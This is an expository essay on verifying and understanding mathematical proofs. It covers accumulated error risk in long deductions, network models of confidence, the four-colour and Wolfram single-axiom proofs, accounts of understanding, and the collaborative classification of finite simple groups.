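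But Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) argues in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk* that the person doing the deducing can still make a mistake. In her example, someone who is 175.9 cm tall believes she will be the same height in a week, and deduces that her height will then be between 175 and 176 cm. She has taken a hormone with a 10 per cent chance of making her grow at least a centimetre by then. She also has a 10 per cent chance of getting the deduction wrong. Suppose knowledge requires a belief formed in this way to be true in at least 90 per cent of the ways things could easily have gone. Her premise just meets this standard, but her conclusion falls short because the premise and the deduction both go right in only 81 per cent of cases.

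Lasonen-Aarnio adds that the premise needn't be risky. Someone could start from a known mathematical truth and run a tiny risk of error at each of many steps. By the end, the risk could be too great for the conclusion to count as knowledge, even if no step contained a mistake. To address this, Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that deduction extends knowledge only while the combined risk from the premises and the reasoning stays small.

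Schechter reaches a similar conclusion about justified belief. He imagines a person who correctly makes a very long series of simple deductions. She should still think she has probably made a mistake somewhere, so she shouldn't be confident of the conclusion, even though she was justified in believing the premise and has no reason to suspect any particular step. Schechter infers that she loses a tiny amount of justification even at steps she gets right. Standard probability theory can't represent this loss, because it makes every logical consequence of a statement at least as probable as the statement itself. The formula for 200 steps avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to claims about the checker, such as "she did step 40 correctly".

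Other philosophers defend deduction. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) argues that competent deduction extends knowledge even from many slightly risky premises, and that in extreme cases people can know truths that were objectively improbable. As Schechter presents this view, the book's author could know that everything in it is true without knowing that she knows. Schechter answers with a case he credits to Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to steer, then learns that a lack of oxygen at her altitude may be affecting her arithmetic without her noticing. Even if she calculated correctly, she would be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking her calculation.

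*Two notions of epistemic risk* (Smith, 2013) separates the risk that builds up over single-premise deductions from the risk that comes with several premises. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* develops this with the example of Beth, a logician. A rival has had a chip put in Beth's brain that has a 90 per cent chance of spoiling any deduction she attempts, but this time it fails to switch on, and she reasons correctly from something she knows. The paper argues that she knows the conclusion, because although she was lucky to reason well, once she had done so the truth of her conclusion was no longer a matter of luck. It compares her to an employee who learns that he is about to be fired because he happens to overhear his boss.

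The same paper attributes the loss of confidence in Schechter's long series to memory. Its example is Sue, who makes one deduction every ten years. She may be fully justified when she finishes each one, then lose some justification before the next. The effect would be much smaller if she took one step per second, but it could still build up over a long enough series.

Beth may well know her conclusion, but her case doesn't apply to a checker, because Beth has no idea that the chip exists. A checker is more like the pilot, because both know that they make mistakes and can't tell from the inside whether they have made any this time. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* doesn't dispute that someone in this position can lose her justification by the end of a long series of deductions. It also defends only deductions from one premise, and the steps of a proof often have several, as line 5 of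 Euclid's proof does.

### Why arguments survive more errors than the formula allows

The formula gives the chance that every step is sound. This is often much lower than the chance that the result is true, because a result can still be true when one of the steps is wrong.

An argument may prove the same claim in more than one way. If a lemma has two independent proofs, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. If a whole theorem has two independent proofs, each with a 67 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 89 per cent.

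Hume noticed that merchants do something like this. He says they rely on the "artificial structure" of their accounts as well as their accountant's skill, because the structure makes the result more probable than skill alone would. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a clerk enters every transaction twice, and the two sets of entries must balance. The totals disagree if he miscopies a figure on one side, but they still balance if he forgets a sale altogether, because it is missing from both sides.

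Many errors are also repairable. Schechter observes that when mathematicians believe they have a proof of something, there usually is a proof of it or of some related result, as with the true theorems for which Lamport and Abadi had written flawed proofs. If 19 in every 20 errors are repairable, the chance that a 200-step proof contains no fatal error is about 90 per cent, even though the chance that it contains no error at all remains 13 per cent. That helps someone who only needs the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the proof still has to find the errors.

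Finally, people can test what follows from a result. Suppose a checker thinks a theorem is 67 per cent likely to be true, and tests a consequence that would certainly hold if it were true and would hold a quarter of the time if it were false. When the consequence holds, the probability that the theorem is true rises to

0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.25),

or about 89 per cent. If a false theorem would have passed nine times out of ten, the same success raises the probability only to 69 per cent. Small examples are often weak tests of this kind, as they were for the belief that Euclid's new number is always prime.

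### A model of claims that support one another

Viteri and DeDeo built a model to explain how mathematicians become nearly certain of long proofs despite Hume's problem. Their simulated reader marks each claim in a proof true or false. Each claim is linked to the claims it relies on and to those that rely on it, so she can reason from premises to conclusions and from plausible conclusions back to premises.

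The reader starts with a slight leaning towards "true" and then goes over the proof, visiting each claim about ten times on average. If most of the linked claims have the opposite mark, she changes the claim to match them. Otherwise she changes it with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(2βD)).

D is the number of linked claims that agree with the claim minus the number that disagree, and β measures how strongly linked claims influence one another. When D is 1, the formula gives the model's error rate for a single step. If that rate is 1 per cent, the reader abandons a claim on one visit in 100 when D is 1, one in about 9,800 when D is 2, and one in about 970,000 when D is 3. Her final confidence in a claim is the share of the time she marks it true.

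In a single chain, the influence of one claim on another fades quickly with distance. But in a network, the number of paths between two claims can grow with distance fast enough to make up for the fading, so belief can spread through the whole proof. A small fall in the error rate produces a sharp rise in confidence. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, after the sudden changes physicists study in materials.

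They applied the model to 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and to five texts by human authors, including Euclid's *Elements* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Confidence rose steeply once the error rate fell below about 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the reader was more than 99 per cent sure of most of the theorems proved in Coq.

| Proof | Claims | Simple formula at 1% error | Confidence in the model |
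|---|---|---|---|
| Four Colour Theorem (in Coq) | 12,407 | about 1 in 10⁵⁴ | 98.9% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Wiles) | 142 | 24% | 94.1% |

Wiles's proof did less well than most, partly because he doesn't cite common facts every time he uses them, which leaves fewer paths between claims.

Too much trust in one direction of reasoning can lower a reader's confidence in the result. With a 10 per cent error rate for reasoning forwards through the Four Colour Theorem, the reader ended up more than 90 per cent confident when she trusted her backward reasoning at about 99 per cent, but less than 90 per cent confident when she trusted it at 99.99 per cent. If she comes to doubt the conclusion, that much trust in backward reasoning leads her to reject good steps.

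Viteri and DeDeo present this as a model of how people come to believe proofs, not of when they should. They didn't test it on readers and had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison. They warn that a flawed theorem may have many plausible consequences, and so lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively".

Another version of *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* applies its model to Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy written in the style of a geometry textbook. The modelled reader ends up 90.6 per cent confident in the *Ethics*, not far below her confidence in Wiles's proof. This hardly shows that Spinoza was probably right, because the model takes into account only how claims connect. A false lemma used in fifty places therefore gains support from fifty consequences, all of which depend on it. Those consequences are evidence for the lemma only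 if somebody has tested them without relying on it.

### Where to spend limited time

A checker with a week can recheck steps, look for an independent route to the result, or test its consequences. A referee who has to vouch for the proof itself must spend most of the week on the steps. A checker who only needs to know whether the result is true should usually start with consequences, because a good test may take minutes and a failure can save her the rest of the week. She should choose tests that a false result would probably fail. These tests can't locate an error in the proof or establish that the proof is sound.

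When she rechecks steps, she should start with the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of the 200 steps are hard, each with an 18 per cent chance of error, and the other 190 are easy, each with a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance that all 200 are sound is about 11 per cent. If she rechecks the ten hard steps and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them, that chance rises to 57 per cent. If she rechecks the 190 easy ones equally well, it rises only to 13 per cent. Viteri and DeDeo's results suggest also giving priority to bottlenecks, where one claim connects two large groups of others. They expect the most damaging errors there, but they haven't tested this on real errors.

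Deriving the result by an independent route is usually the slowest check. It is worth the time when the checker suspects something all the steps share, such as the method, or when every available reader had the same training. She should list the definitions and lemmas that both routes use and recheck them, since one error there could invalidate both.

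## Grasping the whole after every step has been checked

A checker may recheck every hard step of a proof, test some consequences and have no serious doubt about any line, yet be unable to say why the proof goes the way it does. In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each deduction is correct. He answered that for some people it does, but most also want to know why the deductions "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Until they know that, the steps seem arbitrary to them. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under one name, wrote in 1950 that someone who has only verified a proof's deductions, without trying to see the ideas behind that particular chain, hasn't really understood it.

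A theorem that Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses as an example shows the difference in a few lines. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and 5 × 13 = 65 is 4² + 7². One proof is a line of school algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone can verify the theorem by multiplying out both sides and finding that they agree, but they will still have no idea how anybody thought of ac − bd.

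The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The *norm* of a + bi is a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, which takes a little work to show. Since 2 + i has norm 5 and 3 + 2i has norm 13, their product, 4 + 7i, must have norm 65. The odd-looking expressions ac − bd and ad + bc are the two parts of (a + bi)(c + di). This proof needs more theory than the first, but the reader learns where the formula comes from.

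Even the person who wrote a proof can lack this kind of insight. Tappenden's *Proof Style and Understanding in Mathematics I* quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who once proved a theorem without seeing why it was true. This worried him for five or six years, until he understood the reason and found an entirely different proof.

Avigad thinks understanding matters even to a checker who only wants to know whether a result is correct. A fully formal version of an ordinary proof can be enormously long, and a single error would invalidate it, so he doubts that people become confident in ordinary proofs by checking them formally. He thinks they become confident by understanding them. This plausibly describes what mathematicians do, but the faulty textbook proof that fooled Lamport is a reason not to rely on understanding alone.

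### The four-colour theorem

The best-known dispute about verifying a proof without understanding it began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

Appel and Haken's method is easy to describe. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, someone could merge that country into one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that its three neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if a similar argument shows that it can't appear in a smallest map needing five colours. Appel and Haken needed a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one of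 them. Then no smallest map needing five colours could exist, so no map needs five colours.

Appel and Haken's list had about 2,000 arrangements, later cut to 1,482, according to Lamberov's *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2024). They argued by hand that every map must contain one of these arrangements. Computers showed that each arrangement was reducible, which took more than 1,200 hours on three machines. Appel and Haken said that nobody could check that part by hand.

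In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that if mathematicians accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, they had changed what they meant by "proof". A traditional proof is convincing, can be written in a formal language, and is *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and check it. The four-colour proof was not surveyable. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so respected that other Martians accept whatever he says without proof. He asked why a computer's report should prove a theorem if Simon's word does not.

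The comparison between Simon and the computer is unfair in one respect, because people designed the computer and can explain how it works, while nobody can explain Simon's gift. Lamberov adds that the computer's steps are the same kind as in any other proof, and that the only reason people can't check them is that they lack the time and capacity.

Two replies appeared in 1980. Paul Teller argued that surveyability matters to human mathematics but isn't part of mathematics as such. People need to survey a proof to check it, but Teller said a proof too long for them to survey is still a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that the four-colour proof introduced nothing new, because anyone who relies on a long calculation, such as the long addition in Hume's example, already trusts whoever or whatever carried it out.

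Teller seems right that an argument doesn't stop being sound when it becomes too long to read. But his reply doesn't answer Tymoczko's concern about the reader. A reader's reason for believing the theorem includes facts about machines and programs, so she should allow for the chance that they are faulty. Detlefsen and Luker show that she was already doing something similar when she trusted a colleague's arithmetic.

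The mathematician William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, thought the controversy came from people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with whether the theorem was true. If he was right, even Georges Gonthier's later formal proof could not have satisfied them, because it gave them a better reason to believe the theorem but did not make a thousand separate cases any more enlightening.

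### Surveying the steps, the groups and the whole

Ludwig Wittgenstein had also said that a proof must be surveyable, but he meant something different. According to Enayat (2026) in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, he meant that people must be able to reproduce the proof and recognise whether they have reproduced the same one. On this reading, the proof doesn't have to be short or easy, and a reader doesn't have to grasp it all at once.

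If a proof about the number 1,000 uses a row of 1,000 strokes, someone who copies it can't tell by looking whether her copy has only 999. She could count the strokes, but then she is relying on her counting and not on what she can see in the row. The numeral "1,000" is easy to copy and compare. Euclid's six lines pass Wittgenstein's test easily. The four-colour proof is harder to judge, because anyone with the program can run it again but needs a machine to check whether both runs went through the same cases.

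Tymoczko's critics and defenders often used "surveyable" for both following the steps and grasping the whole. *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006), by the philosopher O. B. Bassler, separates the two. In Lamberov's summary, a proof is *locally* surveyable if a reader can follow each step from the one before and recognise the rule behind it, and *globally* surveyable if the reader can grasp its structure and general idea. For a student who checks Euclid's proof line by line without seeing the point, the proof is only locally surveyable. Lamberov thinks the four-colour proof is only globally surveyable, because its main parts and the connections between them are clear but nobody can follow every step.

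Understanding the general idea is much less than checking the whole proof. A reader may know that every map must contain an arrangement from the list without knowing whether the computer worked through the same list as the hand-written argument. The outline would be just as clear if an entry were missing.

Lamberov also describes a middle level, which he calls "mesoscopic", where a person grasps a group of elementary steps together. His examples come from topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. A proof about knots may consist of a series of drawings, and the reader gets from one to the next by imagining a movement of the string, such as passing a loop over a strand. Each movement would take many steps to write out formally, but a trained reader sees it as one. She has learned which movements are allowed, so her imagination follows the same rules as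 the formal steps.

This resembles what the chess master did with familiar patterns of pieces, and it has the same weakness as other chunks. Someone who sees a movement as a single item may not notice a case where it is impossible. Topologists accepted a 1910 proof of Dehn's lemma that turned out to have a gap, which nobody filled until 1957. Lamberov says the links between spatial intuition, rigour and this middle level still need study, probably including experiments.

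In a passage Tappenden quotes, the mathematician Hermann Weyl described how people could make good use of such groups. He recommended separating the different aspects of a subject, making each accessible through its own small set of assumptions, and then combining the partial results. He considered the separation a great art and the recombination purely mechanical. A checker must take more care with the recombination, because parts that are each sound may not fit together.

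### Recovering the plan

Hamami and Morris (2024) argue in *Understanding in mathematics* that Poincaré's dissatisfied reader lacks the plan behind the proof. In their view, a person understands a proof when she can rationally reconstruct that plan. They borrow this idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes how people divide a large intention, such as building a house, into smaller ones, such as digging the foundations. In a proof, every intention is to show that one statement follows from others. The proof's author keeps dividing intentions until each needs only a single inference.

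The plan for Euclid's proof might look like this:

- Show that any finite list of primes is incomplete.
  - Show that some prime is not on the list.
    - Build a number greater than 1 that no listed prime divides (lines 2 and 4).
    - Show that this number has a prime factor (line 3).
    - Infer that the factor is not on the list (line 5).
  - Infer that the list is incomplete (line 6).

The reader has to recover the tree, which means seeing what each line is for, and reproduce the reasoning behind each choice. Hamami and Morris call these the tracking part and the rationality part. For the second part, she has to see that a number no listed prime divides is useful because any prime factor of it must be missing from the list. Multiplying the primes and adding 1 gives such a number, because every listed prime divides the product and so cannot divide the next number.

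A person recovering the plan of the proof meets its lines in a different order from a person verifying it. Line 6 is the last to be verified, but it is near the top of the tree. Hamami and Morris compare this to planning a flight, where a traveller decides on the bus to the airport late in her planning but takes it early in her trip.

Their main example is a proof James McKay published in 1959, which is easy to verify and hard to understand. It concerns *groups*, in which any two members combine to make a member, and each member has one that undoes it. The six ways of moving an equilateral triangle onto itself (leaving it alone, two rotations and three flips) form a group. McKay proved that if a prime p divides the number of members, then the number of members that produce no change when repeated p times is a multiple of p. For the triangle, four moves produce no change when done twice (leaving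 it alone and the flips), and three produce no change when done three times (leaving it alone and the rotations).

The proof takes four steps:

1. List every sequence of p members that together produce no change. If the group has n members, there are nᵖ⁻¹ such sequences, because the first p − 1 members can be anything and the last must undo them.
2. Moving the first member of a sequence to the end gives another sequence on the list. If all its members are the same, the sequence stays as it was. Otherwise it belongs to a set of exactly p different sequences, because p is prime.
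3. So nᵖ⁻¹ is the number of sequences that repeat a single member, plus a multiple of p.
4. Since p divides nᵖ⁻¹, it also divides the number of sequences that repeat a single member, which is the number the theorem is about.

For the triangle with p = 3, there are 36 sequences. Three of them repeat a single member, and the other 33 form 11 sets of three.

A reader can check all this and still wonder why anyone would shuffle sequences to count members. McKay's introduction explains it with the case p = 2. In a table showing the result of combining every pair of members, "no change" appears exactly once in each row. If *a* followed by *b* produces no change, so does *b* followed by *a*, so the "no change" entries off the diagonal come in pairs. If the table has an even number of rows, an even number of these entries must therefore lie on the diagonal, where each member combines with itself.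 Shuffling sequences of p members extends the idea of swapping pairs, and a reader who knows this could have made McKay's choice herself.

Because the plan is a tree, Hamami and Morris can say which branches a reader has missed. They measure how well she understands a proof by the share of the plan she has reconstructed, perhaps giving more weight to the harder choices. The share she needs before people will say she understands the proof depends on the situation.

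Some proofs never had a plan, because the author was lucky or a computer generated the text. Hamami and Morris say that a reader can still proceed as if a rational author had planned the proof, and that later readers often find a better plan than the author's. But a reader may also find a plan that is reasonable but wrong. In the version of Euclid's proof without line 3, a reader who thinks the new number must itself be prime can still give every remaining line a purpose and every choice a reason. She thinks the plan is to build a number that no listed prime divides, and that this number is the missing prime. Nothing in that plan would show her that 30,031 is a counterexample. Hamami and Morris treat verification as a separate process from finding a plan, and this reader needs both.

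### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad starts from what a person who understands a proof can do. In 2008 he listed eleven abilities that people may have in mind when they say someone understands a proof. The table illustrates each ability with an example from Euclid's proof, and the last column gives the type of skill Hamami and Morris assign that ability to.

| Ability | With Euclid's proof | Type |
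|---|---|---|
| Answer challenges and fill in details | Prove that the new number has a prime factor | Verifying |
| Give an overview | "Build a number that no listed prime divides, and take a prime factor" | Planning |
| Recast the proof in other terms | Say that the product and the new number share no factor, without mentioning remainders | General skill |
| Separate key points from routine ones | Pick out the adding of 1 | Planning |
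| Explain why steps are natural | Say why anyone would add 1 | Planning |
| Give examples | 2 and 7 give 15, with factors 3 and 5 | General skill |
| Say where an assumption matters | Line 2 needs a finite list, because nobody can multiply an endless one | Planning |
| Relate it to a simpler proof | Doubling a number and adding 1 always gives an odd number | Planning |
| Generalise it | For any finite list of whole numbers above 1, some prime divides none of them | Verifying |
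| Calculate what the theorem promises | Given 2, 3 and 5, produce 31 | General skill |
| Draw a diagram | Mark the product on a number line, with the new number one place beyond it | General skill |

Avigad at first described understanding as having methods, meaning procedures for reasoning. He came to think this was too detailed. Two people may recognise in different ways that a statement about numbers is a case of a general result in algebra, and what matters is that both can recognise it. He therefore describes what people can do and leaves psychologists and computer scientists to find out how they do it.

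A student could memorise the middle column of the table and give all the right answers without understanding the proof. Asking her something that isn't in the table, such as whether the proof still works if line 2 says to subtract 1, would help show whether she understands it. The proof still works for nearly every list. For example, the list 2 and 7 gives 13, which neither prime divides. It fails for the list containing only 2, because 2 − 1 is 1, which has no prime factor.

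Avigad has a related reply to people who regard abilities as mere outward signs of understanding. He wants an account that also shows how abilities depend on one another. For example, adding large numbers depends on being able to add single digits and keep track of their places. The student with the memorised table lacks the abilities that would normally produce her answers.

He does not say how many abilities a person must have. He accepts that talk of understanding a concept is vague and depends on the context. A checker can still decide which abilities her job requires. A referee must be able to answer challenges and say where each assumption matters. Someone who hopes to extend the theorem must also be able to generalise the proof.

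Hamami and Morris consider the two accounts compatible, since theirs describes how a reader comes to understand a proof and Avigad's describes the resulting understanding. They leave open whether giving examples, calculating and drawing diagrams belong in an account of understanding proofs or in a separate account of general mathematical skill. Giving examples, at least, seems to be part of understanding, because most people would doubt that a reader understood Euclid's plan if she could recite it but couldn't use it on the list 2 and 7.

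### A 307-step proof that nobody understands

Long proofs are hard to grasp, but shortening them doesn't always help. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram found that all of Boolean algebra, the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", follows from one axiom:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c.

In the axiom ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c, the letters can stand for true or false and the dot for "not both". A program found a proof that all of Boolean algebra follows from this one axiom. Twenty-five years later, Wolfram wrote in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that nobody, himself included, had made much headway in understanding the proof.

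The proof has 307 steps. Each step substitutes one established statement into another to get a third. The last steps reach a set of axioms known since 1913 to be enough for Boolean algebra, so the overall plan is clearly to derive the old axioms from the new one. A program can rerun all the steps and confirm that they work, but the statements in between, some as long as 60 symbols, look arbitrary.

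Wolfram concentrated on the part that proves a·b = b·a, which takes 104 steps. Without intermediate lemmas, the same argument would take 83,314 applications of the axiom. The lemmas make the proof about 800 times shorter, but they don't give the reader anything she recognises. He tried several ways of making it easier:

- He looked for common combinations of symbols that deserved names. The names would hardly have shortened the proof or made it clearer.
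- He had the program prove 1,341 short theorems from the axiom and found 49 lemmas that appeared in every proof. Taking all 49 for granted reduced the proof of a·b = b·a to 51 lemmas, but it seemed no easier to understand.
- He took two useful lemmas for granted and cut the proof of another statement from 56 steps to nine. He still found the steps remarkably hard to follow.

That last proof has only nine steps, few enough for one of Lamport's groups, so its length can't be what makes it obscure. Part of the difficulty is that many of the steps change both statements at once so that they fit together, and a reader has to relate several things at the same time. She also can't see why one step was chosen over another. The program kept as many as a million candidate lemmas while it searched, and it used the ones that led to the goal. Most people would find that a poor answer to Poincaré's question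 about why the deductions come in this order.

The four-colour proof is much longer than Wolfram's but easier to grasp in one respect. Its computer part does the same kind of job for every arrangement, so a person who understands that job knows what each case is for. Wolfram found no such pattern in his proof.

He suspects that the theorem "just happens to be true" and that no explanation is much shorter than the proof. He bases this on long experience with simple programs whose behaviour he could discover only by running them. His failed attempts to find a shorter explanation are weaker evidence, since it may require an idea from another part of mathematics, as the formula for sums of squares did. He also asked language models for help. One wrongly assumed that the grouping of the symbols didn't matter, but that was no later than January 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since.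 He has left the problem open as a challenge.

Anyone can use Wolfram's theorem without understanding its proof, but they can't learn a method from the proof that way. Enayat describes a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav about a machine that instantly determines whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought mathematicians would still want proofs, even though they would no longer need them to find out what is true, because proofs contain methods and connections that people use on other problems. Enayat expects AI systems to produce a great many obscure proofs, many of them certified as correct by proof assistants, while human understanding falls behind.

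### Testing for a grasp of the whole

A reader's feeling that she understands a proof is unreliable, so she needs a way to test it. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2012) proposed a model for assessing how well students understand proofs. Some of its questions concern individual statements, such as what a term means or why a claim follows. For others, the student must summarise the whole proof, divide it into parts, use its method elsewhere or illustrate it with an example.

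A checker can adapt the model into four tasks and do them without looking at the page. The answers here are for the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction.

1. **Summarise the proof in a sentence or two.** If the square of a fraction were 2, then 2 would divide both its top and its bottom, even after someone had reduced it as far as possible. A list of the steps in order doesn't count as a summary.
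2. **Say what each part is for.** Step 1 puts the fraction in its lowest terms. Steps 2 and 3 show that it isn't in its lowest terms after all. The lemma gets from the square of a number back to the number.
3. **Say where the proof uses each assumption.** Steps 2 and 3 use the assumption that the fraction's square is 2. Only step 4 uses the fact that the top and bottom have no common divisor greater than 1.
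4. **Use the method on something else.** It works for the square root of 3, with 3 in place of 2 throughout. It has to fail for the square root of 4, which is 2. The lemma is what fails, because 4 divides 2² but doesn't divide 2.

The fourth task is the hardest to pass by memory alone. Tappenden makes a similar point about whole branches of mathematics. A new way of setting up a subject may give people a false sense of insight, and they find out by seeing whether the new setup keeps helping them solve problems.

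The evidence for tests of this kind is encouraging but limited. In the experiment by Fuller and colleagues, most students who read the ordinary version of the primes proof could apply it to an example, but fewer than half could use its idea in another problem. A person who passes one task may fail another, so it makes sense to set several. The self-explanation training that Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested also raised students' scores on a comprehension test, as we would expect if the test measured understanding.

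But the participants were students reading short proofs, and some questions asked them only to recognise a good summary, which is easier than writing one. Neither experiment tested whether people who do well on such tasks are better at finding errors in a long proof. A checker who passes all four should still keep her record of step checks, since a person can summarise a false proof well.

For a long proof, she should do the four tasks for each major part as well as for the whole, and note which ones she fails. If she can explain five lemmas but doesn't know what the sixth is for, she can ask the author about it. The author may have a good reason for including it, or may discover that the proof never uses it.

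## Dividing the checking among many people

Some proofs are too long for one person to check. Someone who checks five pages every working day would need about eight years to finish a 10,000-page proof, and would first have to learn every method it uses. People therefore divide the work. Each checker knows that her own part is sound and takes other people's word for the rest, so it is unclear who, if anyone, knows that the theorem is true.

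### Knowing on someone else's word

The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), describes five people who establish a result that none of them could establish alone. Euclid's proof about primes fits his pattern, if we imagine that each part takes years of training:

- A knows that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
- B knows that no prime on the list divides the new number.
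- C takes A's word, and infers that the new number has a prime factor.
- D takes B's word and C's word, and infers that a prime is missing from the list.
- E takes D's word that the list is incomplete.

Suppose A, B and C each know part of the argument. D has checked only the last inference, and E has checked nothing. It's hard to say which of them knows that the list is incomplete.

Hardwig's real example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then analysed the data, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

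Hardwig dislikes the conclusion that nobody knows the results of work like this, because much of science would then not be knowledge. He offers two alternatives and leaves the choice to the reader. Either D and E know the result without having the evidence for it, or the five people know it as a group and no single member does.

The first alternative allows people to know things they don't understand. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. If he confirms the physicist's credentials, he would apparently know this without any idea what a quark is. The alternative also conflicts with the view, defended by Feldman and Conee in *Evidentialism* (1985), that evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified. Someone who holds that view can answer that D's word is evidence for E.

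Hardwig disagrees, because the case for the result is no stronger after E hears about it than it was before. But if D is usually right, D's word should make E more confident, and most people would call that evidence. Hardwig's observation is still important when counting checks, because if ten people believe a lemma because Ruth checked it, only one person has checked it. A chain of trust also has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and E may not be able to tell whether it does. She can ask other experts about D, but then she is relying on them.

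The second alternative keeps the idea that whoever knows a result must have the evidence for it. But if A, B and C publish their facts in three different journals and nobody ever puts them together, it would be odd to say that mathematicians as a group know that the list is incomplete. Even when somebody has put them together, E still has to decide whether to use the result, so she needs her own reason to trust the group.

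### A list of every finite simple group

Mathematicians faced this problem on a very large scale when they set out to classify the finite simple groups. The six ways of moving an equilateral triangle onto itself form a group, which breaks down into two smaller ones. The three rotations form a group of three. If we ignore rotation and ask only whether the triangle has been turned over, the two possibilities form a group of two. A *simple* group is one that doesn't break down in this way.

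Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, but the same simple groups can combine to form different finite groups. The six rotations of a regular hexagon also break down into a group of two and a group of three, yet these combine differently than they do in the triangle's six moves.

Ronald Solomon, who worked on the classification, states the theorem in a 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. Every finite simple group belongs to one of these types:

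- groups with a prime number of members, which behave like the rotations of a regular polygon
- alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that someone can make with an even number of swaps
- groups of Lie type, many of which consist of grids of numbers called matrices, with entries from a finite number system
- 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, of which the smallest has 7,920 members and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³

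The hard part is showing that the list is complete. Mathematicians assume that some simple group is missing and study a smallest such group, much as Appel and Haken studied a smallest map that needs five colours. Any smaller simple group inside this missing group must already be on the list.

Mathematicians then divided the possibilities into four cases: small odd, large odd, small even and large even. For groups of matrices, "odd" and "even" describe the size of the number system, and "small" and "large" describe the size of the grid. But a missing group might have nothing to do with matrices, so mathematicians had to define all four cases without assuming that it did.

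More than 100 mathematicians worked on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups over more than 30 years. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, puts its size in 1981 at 300 to 500 articles and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. Nobody was in charge of the project, though Daniel Gorenstein came closest, with a 16-step plan he proposed in 1971. The philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), take his vague page estimates as a sign that even he had a limited grasp of the whole proof.

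Reviewers could not fully check some parts. Paul Fong reviewed a 260-page paper by Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein and admitted that he had not read or followed every detail. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter. When an interviewer asked about it, he answered, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." According to Steingart, group theorists relied on the authors' reputations instead. Fong had also been Brauer's student, so he was more likely than an outsider to share any blind spot Brauer had.

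Group theorists knew that the papers contained many mistakes, most of which they called local errors, meaning that an expert could correct them with known methods and without changing the theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof *fixable* if all its errors are of this kind. They note that the line between local errors and more serious ones is unclear. In practice, calling an error local is a prediction about how easily someone could correct it, and nobody can be sure of the prediction until someone has corrected the error.

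### The missing case

Gorenstein announced that the proof had been complete since February 1981. It needed the classification of the *quasithin* groups, which make up the small even case. Geoff Mason had announced this classification around 1980 but never published it. *Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher, 1998) explains that a few people had a large manuscript of Mason's, which had reached them slowly, one section at a time. Nobody realised that it was incomplete until the few years before 1998. Mason had moved to another subject and didn't want to finish it.

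Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again in January 1996, according to another chapter called *Quasithin Groups* (1998), and published their work in 2004 in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. They found no new groups, as Mark Ronan's *The Classification* records. The error still wasn't local, since it took that many pages to correct. Mathematicians had been using the classification theorem to solve other problems since about 1980, as Aschbacher says in an article extracted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*.

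Whether group theorists knew the theorem during those years depends on what supported their belief. They didn't have a complete proof, but they could argue that so many people had studied simple groups from so many directions that somebody would have come across another one if it existed. People reason in the same way when they conclude that two countries are not at war because they would have heard about it. This reasoning works only if somebody is looking for the thing, would recognise it, has had enough time to find it and would tell others.

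The argument is stronger for missing groups than for missing proofs. Anyone who found a new simple group could publish it and had good reason to. But journals don't systematically publish errors, and the gap in Mason's manuscript went unrecognised for more than a decade.

The experts even had doubts about whether the classification had missed any groups. The mathematician David Goldschmidt once asked John Thompson, a leading group theorist, to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found one. Thompson thought he would have no chance. Mark Ronan also quotes a worry that somebody might have wrongly ruled out a group because they didn't really believe it existed.

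Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists around 1980 may have been justified in believing that the proof had no serious errors, but could not have known it. This seems right, even though the theorem is, as far as anyone can tell, true. They suggest that group theorists may now be in a position to know that nothing is missing, provided that people have kept reading the proofs and looking for new groups.

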